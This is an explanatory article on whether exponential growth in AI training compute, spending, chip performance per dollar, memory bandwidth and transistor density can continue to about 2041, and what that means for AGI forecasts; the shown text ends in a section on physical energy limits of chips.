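# Will computing keep improving exponentially to about 2041, and how likely does that make AGI?

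## What has been growing exponentially in computing, and why is it linked to AGI?

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential rate for more than sixty years, and for several decades forecasters have used that trend to predict when machines will match human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts. Today the argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it also rests on much steeper trends. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, finds that the amount of computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, which is faster than chips alone ever improved.

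Transistor counts, chip prices, budgets and the efficiency of algorithms have all changed exponentially, for separate reasons. Popular versions of the argument tend to group them together as "computing power", but whether the trend can continue to about 2041, and what that would mean for AGI and robots, depends on which one is meant.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. If it multiplies by g each year, it doubles every log 2 / log g years and gains log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. For example, a quantity that grows 5x a year doubles every 5.2 months and gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and when one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate on that scale is the sum of theirs.

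The most famous exponential trend in computing is the growth in the number of components on an integrated circuit, or chip. A chip carries many components on one piece of silicon, most importantly transistors, which are electronic switches. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil too many chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip, and observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

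The growth came about as predicted, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke it down by cause. Since 1959 the component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to designers' "cleverness" in wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. But there was little wasted surface left, and Moore expected only one more factor of four from cleverness. So, although growth had not yet slowed, Moore forecast that it would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people now call Moore's law.

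Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The industry relied on a second rule to make transistors faster without making chips hotter. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues set out this rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower the voltage by the same factor, the circuit switches κ times faster and draws 1/κ² as much power. Since κ² times as many circuits fit in the same area, the power per unit of area stays the same. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), κ was typically 1.4 per generation of chips, so each generation brought twice the transistors and about 40% more speed for the same heat and roughly the same cost.

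Dennard and colleagues had also noticed that how sharply a transistor shuts off does not scale. Some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, by a tenth of a volt. Leakage was too small to matter while thresholds were near 0.8 volts, but by the early 2000s it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, and voltages almost stopped falling. Designers had meanwhile raised clock speeds faster than the rule allowed, and processors had reached about 130 watts, the most that air cooling can handle. Single-processor speed had grown more than 50% a year for sixteen years, but its growth now slowed sharply.

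Transistors were still getting smaller, but using them to make one processor ever more elaborate was inefficient. According to the National Research Council, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 would be in the same manufacturing technology, but it drew 23 times the power. Several simpler processors side by side do more work per watt, provided that programmers can split the task between them. That is hard for much ordinary software but easy for neural networks, because training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 research post, dates the modern era of AI computing to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its developers trained on graphics processors in 2012.

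No buyer can pay for a processor ten times faster than the best one designers can make, but a buyer whose task can be split across many chips can order ten times as many.

### What goes into an AI model

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a non-whole number. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Price-performance is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total processing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them.

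Algorithmic progress also lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites an OpenAI analysis by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained newer image networks until they matched AlexNet and found that the best needed 44 times less compute. Effective compute is the number of raw operations multiplied by this kind of efficiency gain, which gives the amount of compute a developer would have needed with the old methods. For example, a run with ten times the operations and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

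Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the current growth of training compute, training cost and chip performance per dollar. The figure for algorithms comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis and is by far the least certain, with a range from 2x to 6x. The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after fifteen years |
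| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 30 billion |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | 6.6 months | 0.54 | 150 million |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 14 million |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 21 months | 0.17 | 400 |
| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | 1.41x | 24 months | 0.15 | 180 |

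Small differences in the yearly growth rate become enormous over fifteen years. Two forecasters may both predict exponential growth to 2041, but if one means Moore's law and the other means training compute, their predictions differ by a factor of more than a hundred million.

### The argument

Stated carefully, the case for expecting AGI from these trends has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardware keeps improving, so that a dollar buys exponentially more computing.
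2. Algorithms keep improving, so that each operation achieves more.
3. More effective compute yields more general ability.
4. Therefore AGI and capable robots become likely within about fifteen years.

The third premise has the least to do with engineering, and its usual support is historical. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers who build their own knowledge into AI systems do well for a while but are then overtaken by general methods, search and learning, that make use of more computation. The writer Gwern Branwen put forward a bolder version, the strong scaling hypothesis, under which ever larger networks of a suitable design will develop ever more sophisticated behavior without further fundamental insight. Even if that is right, the conclusion also requires that fifteen years of growth be enough to reach the effective compute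 AGI needs.

The first premise also has a gap. It is about better hardware, but the 5x trend that makes the argument look so strong measures how much computing developers use, which can grow because chips improve or because developers buy more chips.

### Why the curve alone cannot settle it

"Keeps improving" is the phrase that needs defending in the first two premises. Nothing physical grows exponentially forever, and many processes that start out that way turn out to be S-curves. The standard example, the logistic curve, obeys

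dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where y is the size of the thing, k its initial growth rate and L its ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential for all practical purposes. At half the ceiling the curve reaches its turning point, and from there it flattens.

Fitting such a curve to the data so far usually fails to reveal the ceiling, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate, k, but almost none about the ceiling, L. In one family of curves that they construct, growth stays exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not reveal whether the ceiling is low or high. Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the date of their forecast. Predictions of peak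 oil are the classic example of failed forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have gone on announcing an imminent peak ever since, and production has kept rising.

The research group METR measures AI by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the same data and puts the turning point, after which growth slows, at June 2025. The fit minimizes error in the task lengths themselves, whereas METR used their logarithms, so a few recent models with long task lengths largely determine the curve's shape. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) reports that the next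 model released landed above the predicted curve.

A second idea in the same paper holds up better. Ge and colleagues treat AI ability as a product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, and prove that such a product can keep climbing steeply until the last component passes its inflection point. They count ordinary language models as one component and training models to reason step by step as the next. This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and traced it to reasoning models. The idea also implies that a smooth exponential is not evidence that any one component is growing smoothly, or that a new component will arrive when the current one flattens.

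For people with no idea what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this gives AI's improvement a median of seven more years, a 22% chance of ending in less than two, and a little under one chance in three of lasting another fifteen. But we know something about what drives the growth of computing, so we can look at the factors separately, as Moore did in 1975.

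### How much of the growth is money

The computing in a training run equals the money spent on it times the computing that each dollar buys. Growth in training compute is therefore roughly growth in spending times growth in price-performance. Epoch AI puts the first at 3.5x a year. For the second, its estimates run from 1.35x to the 1.49x of recent years, so take 1.4x:

3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9

which is very close to the measured 5x. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplies log 3.5 / log 4.9, or 79%, of the growth. Other values in Epoch AI's range for price-performance move that share only between 76% and 81%. Nearly four-fifths of the rise in training compute is money.

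The same pattern appears in earlier data. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown attributed a factor of 37,500 to spending and parallel use of chips, which leaves a factor of about eight for better hardware. They called their breakdown highly speculative, but it would have to be badly wrong for better hardware to have been the main source of growth.

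Longer training runs do blur it. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips does twice the computing, and its bill doubles as well if the developer pays by the hour, yet nobody has bought a single extra chip. Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 in a different way, into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer training (1.53x). Duration comes to about a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. So some of what looks like rising investment is really the same equipment working for more months. (The 1.41x here is speed per chip, which is not the same as price-performance, since a faster chip may also cost more.)

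The split matters because the parts reach different limits at different times. Duration will reach its limit first. Developers who start a training run later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length a run is no longer worth continuing. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around 2027. After that, developers will need even more chips to sustain the same pace of growth.

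Price-performance depends on physics and manufacturing, and could perhaps keep improving for a long time, but only slowly. At 1.4x a year, it would take fifteen years to improve by a factor of about 160, while training compute now grows that much in a little over three years.

Spending has grown fastest, and its limit is the easiest to see. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its total compute spending is growing 4x a year. If that continued, Anthropic's annual compute spending would exceed the world economy's current annual output, well over $100 trillion, within six years. Growth in spending therefore has to slow long before 2041, regardless of progress in chips and algorithms.

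## Are AI chips still improving as fast as they used to?

Once growth in spending slows, better chips will have to supply more of the growth in computing. Published measurements of how fast chips are improving differ. Transistor counts on ordinary processors have fallen behind Moore's law, while the peak speed of AI chips has grown almost as fast as processor speeds did in the late 1990s. But AI chips have become more expensive and use more power, and much of their speed came from design changes that engineers can make only once. Most estimates of growth in AI-chip performance per dollar fall between 33% and 49% a year, close to the 41% that Moore's law implies for transistors.

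### Ordinary processors

The clearest slowdown is in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026) compared average transistor counts on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 with the path that Moore's law implies, and concluded that the law is "definitely slowing". The comparison is among the first results from a processor database that Koomey Analytics has been building with colleagues at MIT. Growth in the speed of a single processor slowed earlier and much more sharply. It once exceeded 50% a year, but the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson put it at only 3% in a 2018 lecture cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

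The slower improvement of CPUs mattered little to AI until recently, because neural networks do most of their arithmetic on other chips. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, give the CPU more to do. Quartz reports that the chipmaker AMD expects data centers to move from one CPU for every four or eight AI chips toward one for each. AMD sells CPUs, so it has an interest in that forecast. If the forecast is right, CPUs will become a larger part of AI hardware.

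### Performance per dollar

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of the money goes to Nvidia. Its recent generations are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell (which includes the GB200 and GB300) and, in 2026, Rubin.

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Popular chips count for more in this average than rare ones. Epoch AI measures the performance of each of 24 chips by multiplying the peak operations per second on its specification sheet by the number of bits in each number it operates on. Otherwise, a chip would look twice as good merely for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

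Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, the GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The 49% figure therefore mostly reflects one change of chip generation, averaged over three years. Its interval is based on how widely twelve quarterly figures scatter around a line, so it doesn't account for the chance that the next generation will bring a smaller improvement or arrive later.

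Some of the gain also came from prices. According to Epoch AI, the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which after inflation made the same chip 25% better value. Nvidia's profit margin matters even more. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, but this compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges its customers. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar advantage for Amazon's newest chip in use, with up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar. If competition squeezed Nvidia's margin, buyers would get a sudden, one-time improvement without any better engineering.

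Epoch AI's older estimates show slower improvement. It studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. Growth was 40% a year for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used and 26% for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI rejected "Huang's law" as far too optimistic. This is the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years (90% a year). Epoch AI also judged a doubling time of under two years implausible, but the recent estimate is 1.7 years.

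But the two studies measure different things. The older one gave every GPU model equal weight regardless of sales, and it measured speed on 32-bit numbers while AI developers were moving to shorter ones. Its figure fairly summarizes GPUs in general over fifteen years. The newer figure is closer to the improvement AI companies have been getting, but it covers too short a period to establish a long-run trend.

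### Nvidia's chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record of the chips that matter most. It covers 102 Nvidia data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fits an exponential trend to each specification. The table gives growth per year for all the chips and for the best-performing chip of each year. Memory here means the chips that sit beside the processor, and bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor.

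| Quantity | All chips | Best chip of each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| Power draw | 4.6% | 8.6% |

The 68.7% growth rate is only slightly below that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. But under Dennard scaling, chips got faster while their cost and heat stayed roughly the same. The power draw of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, and its price rose even faster. Across all the chips, 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law.

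Even for speed alone, studies disagree widely. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that speed at 16 bits grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find 62%. The estimates differ mainly because Rahman counts the gains from specialized matrix units separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include them in the trend. Including them is right for measuring what users got, but a forecast for the next fifteen years depends more on whether such gains can happen again.

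### Which gains can be repeated

By Epoch AI's score, Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 performs roughly 200 times as well as its P100 from 2016. Moore's law would have multiplied the number of transistors by 23 over those nine years. So even if Nvidia had kept up with Moore's law, a factor of about nine must have come from using transistors better.

Chips have traditionally improved through smaller transistors, and manufacturers can keep shrinking them until they reach physical or economic limits. They can also use more silicon per chip. The machines that print circuits cover only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a single die, or piece of silicon. Nvidia's dies had come close to that cap, so with Blackwell the company began joining dies with a link fast enough for them to work as one chip. It can join more, but twice the silicon costs far more to make and draws far more power, so this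 raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar.

Specialization gave a large gain that is mostly used up. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Nvidia's Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, multiply small tables of numbers directly, and each of the first ones did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together made the best chips about ten times faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Without that gain, growth over the eighteen years would have been about 48% a year instead of 69%. Designers can enlarge Tensor Cores, but they cannot repeat the gain from first moving the arithmetic onto them. Nvidia has also stopped prioritizing 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need and AI does not. The 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked in 2022.

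The gains from using shorter numbers have a firmer limit. Neural networks can work with a surprising amount of rounding, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 gives a fourfold speedup. But a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Another halving would leave four values, and one more would leave two. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that these gains can continue, and note that much of the steepness of Huang's law comes from comparing chips at different precisions.

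The choice of number format can still change a comparison a great deal. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling, America would have 21 times as much newly produced AI computing as China in 2026 using Blackwell's 8-bit speed, and 49 times using its 4-bit speed. Epoch AI's correction, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, only partly removes this problem. Nvidia's B300, a version of Blackwell, is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its corrected speed is still about 1.6 times as high at 4 bits.

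Skipping zeros doubles the speed listed on the specification sheet again. Since 2020, Tensor Cores have been able to run twice as fast when at least two of every four numbers in a block are zero, but models that don't fit this pattern get no speedup from it.

### Waiting for memory

A chip can do arithmetic only on data that has reached it. Between 2007 and 2025, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chips grew 30% a year faster than their memory bandwidth, so the chips increasingly have to wait for data.

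Nvidia's B200 shows how long. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 180 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 8 TB (8,000 GB) a second and a peak speed of 9,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Suppose it runs a language model with 200 billion internal numbers, or weights, of 4 bits each. They take up 100 GB. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word) for one user, the chip has to read every weight once and do one multiplication and one addition with it:

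- Reading: 100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 12.5 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 400 billion operations ÷ 9,000 trillion per second = 0.044 milliseconds

The chip spends more than 99% of its time waiting, so a processor with ten times the peak speed wouldn't produce the next token any sooner.

The remedy is to serve many users at once, because the chip then reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, as Tom's Hardware explains. In this example, reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic at about 280 users. But the chip must also store each user's session so far, and 280 users would share the remaining 80 GB, which leaves less than 0.3 GB each. Agents have especially long sessions because the results of each step become input to the next.

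When memory runs out, the system discards old material and computes it again. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius on eight B300 chips running coding agents. With only the chips' own memory, 60% of the work of reading input repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage for old material multiplied output per chip-hour by 3.7. WEKA sells storage, so it had reason to choose a favorable case, but both runs used the same processors.

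Chipmakers have responded by giving new chips much more memory bandwidth. The H100 had 3.35 TB a second and the B200 has 8, while weijinresearch's *The Token Economy Has a Speed Problem China Can't Yet Solve* gives 22 for Rubin. Bandwidth has therefore grown about 60% a year since 2022, double the long-run rate. However, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* point out that memory latency, the delay before requested data starts to arrive, has not improved.

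Another option is to put the memory on the processor itself. The Groq 3 LPU does this and has a bandwidth of 150 TB a second, according to Weijinresearch. Each chip holds only 0.5 GB, so the model in the example would need 200 of them.

Bandwidth is also expensive. Across Nvidia's data center chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size per dollar grew only 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar 7.8%, while 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8%. Both Hopper and Blackwell depend on high-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, and IFP notes that the two generations compete for much of the same supply. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it misses any change in memory costs in 2026. If memory stays scarce, the cost of running AI could fall much more slowly than the price of arithmetic.

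### Useful work against peak speed

In November 2026 Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to peak speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by how much work they can do when running models, accounting for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' account of the results, the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but can do about 25 times as much agent work.

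Differences in memory can produce a tenfold gap between the two measures. A model that fills 500 GB leaves 140 GB for users' sessions on eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total. On eight B300s, which have 2,144 GB, it leaves 1,644 GB. The newer system has 3.4 times the memory but room for almost twelve times as many sessions.

Capacity also depends on how chips are connected. The GB300 and B300 use the same silicon, but the GB300 comes in closely linked groups of 72 and the B300 in groups of eight. On the index, the GB300 has about 1.9 times the B300's capacity.

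Li then combined the index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and found that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold while raw 8-bit computing rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore support about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. These figures are modeled and cover one kind of work over one year. The gain also partly reflects memory and links catching up with arithmetic. Once a chip has enough memory and fast enough links, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, and useful capacity can grow no faster than raw computing.

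Peak speed can also overstate progress. Even well-tuned software often reaches only a third to a half of a chip's peak speed. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that the GB300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of the GB200 but delivered at most 1.4 times as much output on a reasoning model, even though it also has more memory.

A new chip generation's apparent gain depends mostly on the task. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per unit of power as the GB300. Three months later, in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) reported a gain on an industry benchmark of more than 10 times for agents, but at most a doubling of speed in training.

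Measured performance also depends on the number of simultaneous users. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second when handling 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each user got 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but total output fell to 804. A vendor will therefore find an enormous improvement if it compares two systems at a per-user speed that the older one can barely reach.

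Peak speed is still the better guide to the growth of training compute. Training processes many tokens at once, so the chip reuses each weight many times and waits less for memory. The very large recent gains let AI companies run many more agents on a given number of chips, but don't let them train a model 10 or 30 times as large on the same chips.

### Energy efficiency

Chips have improved faster per watt than per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt grew 55.4% a year, counting only Nvidia's best chip of each year. This figure includes the one-time gains from matrix units and 16-bit hardware, so it is probably too high as a forecast.

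The recent gains are again much larger for agents. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while keeping every agent above a minimum speed. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on this test as the H200, the last major Hopper chip. Here too, much of the difference comes from more memory and larger groups of linked chips.

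Energy efficiency has not kept up with demand for training compute. Training compute grows about 5x a year, while efficiency improves 1.55x and training runs get 1.53x longer, so power needs grow about 2.1x a year. This agrees well with Epoch AI's finding that the power requirements of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025.

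## How much further can chips improve by about 2041?

Most of the one-time gains from matrix units and shorter numbers have been used up, so further improvement depends more on shrinking transistors, stacking them, and making chips more cheaply. The industry's plan for transistors runs to 2041 and implies that their density will grow about 10% a year, compared with 41% under Moore's law. Physical limits allow much more improvement than that, but most of it is hard to achieve. A reasonable range for performance per dollar in 2041 is 15 to 150 times today's.

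### The manufacturing roadmap

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node. The Belgian research institute imec, which develops future nodes with the large manufacturers, updated its roadmap in May 2026. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that the roadmap runs from today's "2 nanometer" node to a "0.2 nanometer" node around 2041. These names are marketing labels, and no part of a 2 nanometer (nm) chip measures 2 nm.

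Two other numbers on the roadmap are physical dimensions of the standard logic cells that designers use to build chips. One is the cell's height. The other is the gate pitch, the distance between neighboring transistor gates, which largely sets the cell's width. Multiplying the two shows roughly how densely logic can be packed. Most of the dates below come from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

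| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (2026 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 nm | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| 0.5 nm | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| 0.3 nm | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density rises 3.2-fold by 2038, or about 10% a year. It would rise 44-fold if the node names were real lengths, and 64-fold if it followed Moore's law. The gate pitch stays at about 42 nm from 2030 until the mid-2030s, so most of the gain has to come from shorter cells.

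Smaller cells need finer printing. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the chip with light, and the size of the finest detail they can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The best machines in mass production, made by the Dutch company ASML, use light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33 and can print details as small as 13 nm. Their successors have an aperture of 0.55 and can print details of 8 nm. The first commercial one passed its acceptance tests at Intel in December 2025, and TrendForce's *imec Achieves Single-Patterning High-NA EUV Milestones* (2025) reports that imec has used the technology to print patterns with a 20 nm pitch. Machines with an aperture of 0.75, which imec may need for the 2038 node, are still only planned. By the same proportion, they would print details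 of about 6 nm.

Manufacturers are also moving the power supply to the back of the chip. On most chips, power enters from the front and passes through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. Supplying it from the back shortens the path, wastes less energy and leaves more of the front for signal wires. Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, have each developed a version.

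The biggest change on the roadmap, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), also seems to require power from the back of the chip. A CFET stacks the two types of transistor used in logic circuits, which currently sit side by side. In Intel's experiments, stacking them shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%.

CFETs work in laboratories but are far from mass production. TSMC has demonstrated a circuit of about a thousand transistors. *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published by imec in September 2026, reports that a new way of connecting the bottom transistors from the back raised the share that survive manufacturing from 45% to 85%. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and almost all of them have to work.

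IBM is more optimistic. In June 2026 it presented a stacked design that it calls 0.7 nm. *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the design offers up to 50% more performance and 70% better energy efficiency than IBM's 2 nm technology. IBM believes the design allows at least another decade of scaling, according to *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026).

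The expected dates keep getting later, however. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an older imec roadmap on which CFETs arrive in 2028. By mid-2026 imec expected them around 2033, at the 0.7 nm node. In November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put commercial use at 2036 and the 0.5 nm node, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Even these dates may be too early, since Wccftech notes that on another imec roadmap the year given for a node is when its development is complete, not when production begins.

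After CFETs, imec plans to replace the silicon channel with materials a few atoms thick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC have made such transistors on a full-size wafer with standard production tools, and that 94% of the transistors worked. This technology would matter mainly at the very end of the period to 2041.

### Stacking whole layers, and the heat

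The cell dimensions already include the gain from CFETs, but not the gain from a second way of building upward, stacking whole layers of circuits. imec expects chips after 2030 to consist of several tiers, with dense logic on the newest node and memory and other parts on cheaper ones. Huawei already sells a phone processor with folded logic. According to 凤凰网, folding raised its transistor density by 53.5%.

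Stacking should help most with the memory bottleneck. imec plans to build fast memory into the interposer, the layer that connects a processor to its memory chips. This memory's bandwidth would rise 200-fold between the 2028 node and 2041, from 0.01 to 2 TB a second per square millimeter. If that works, running models could become cheaper much faster than we would expect from the density figures.

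Stacking logic does less to lower the price of arithmetic, because the second layer also costs money to make. It also makes cooling harder. An H100 draws 700 watts and its die covers 814 square millimeters, or about 86 watts per square centimeter. Stacking two such layers would double the heat that has to leave through the same surface. Unless cooling improves, both layers can run at full speed only if each operation takes half the energy.

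Heat is also a problem during manufacture. Making transistors normally takes temperatures of around 1,000 °C, which would ruin a finished layer underneath. *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) describes how a University of Illinois team avoided this by doing the hot steps in advance on thin, flexible sheets of silicon, then applying the sheets at under 200 °C. The team built three layers with working logic and memory, but the circuits need higher voltages than normal, which makes the heat in use worse.

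### How much energy an operation must take

Stacking makes energy per operation the quantity to watch, and physics sets a minimum for it. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k · T · ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

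An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum. That figure overstates the gap, because each 16-bit operation involves many operations on single bits, as Sharma (2026) points out in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. A compact 16-bit multiplier has roughly 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, which would put the H100 at about 500,000 times the minimum. Other estimates are similar. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) puts the gap at less than a million times, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at a thousand to a million times for a single logic gate.

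Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap. Landauer's minimum applies to a bit that may flip at random, and holding a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times more energy. Wires are a bigger problem. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, and the charge a given length of wire stores per volt has hardly changed since 2007. At today's 0.7 volts, charging a wire only 240 nm long takes about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum. Lowering the voltage helps until the transistors no longer shut off properly. In theory they can work at 0.036 volts, but a transistor would then carry at most four times as much current when on as when off.

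Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. In *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, Lee (2026) argues that moving data could make AI's growth plateau unless engineers put computing closer to memory. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix, which would benefit from that change, but the physics is not controversial.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional chips can go. They wrote the energy per operation as

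E = Q · N + C · L · N · V²

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy lost in each switch, C the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. They then drew random values for each from a plausible range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V and 30 to 3,000 switches for N. The middle of the resulting distribution is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is large: one standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

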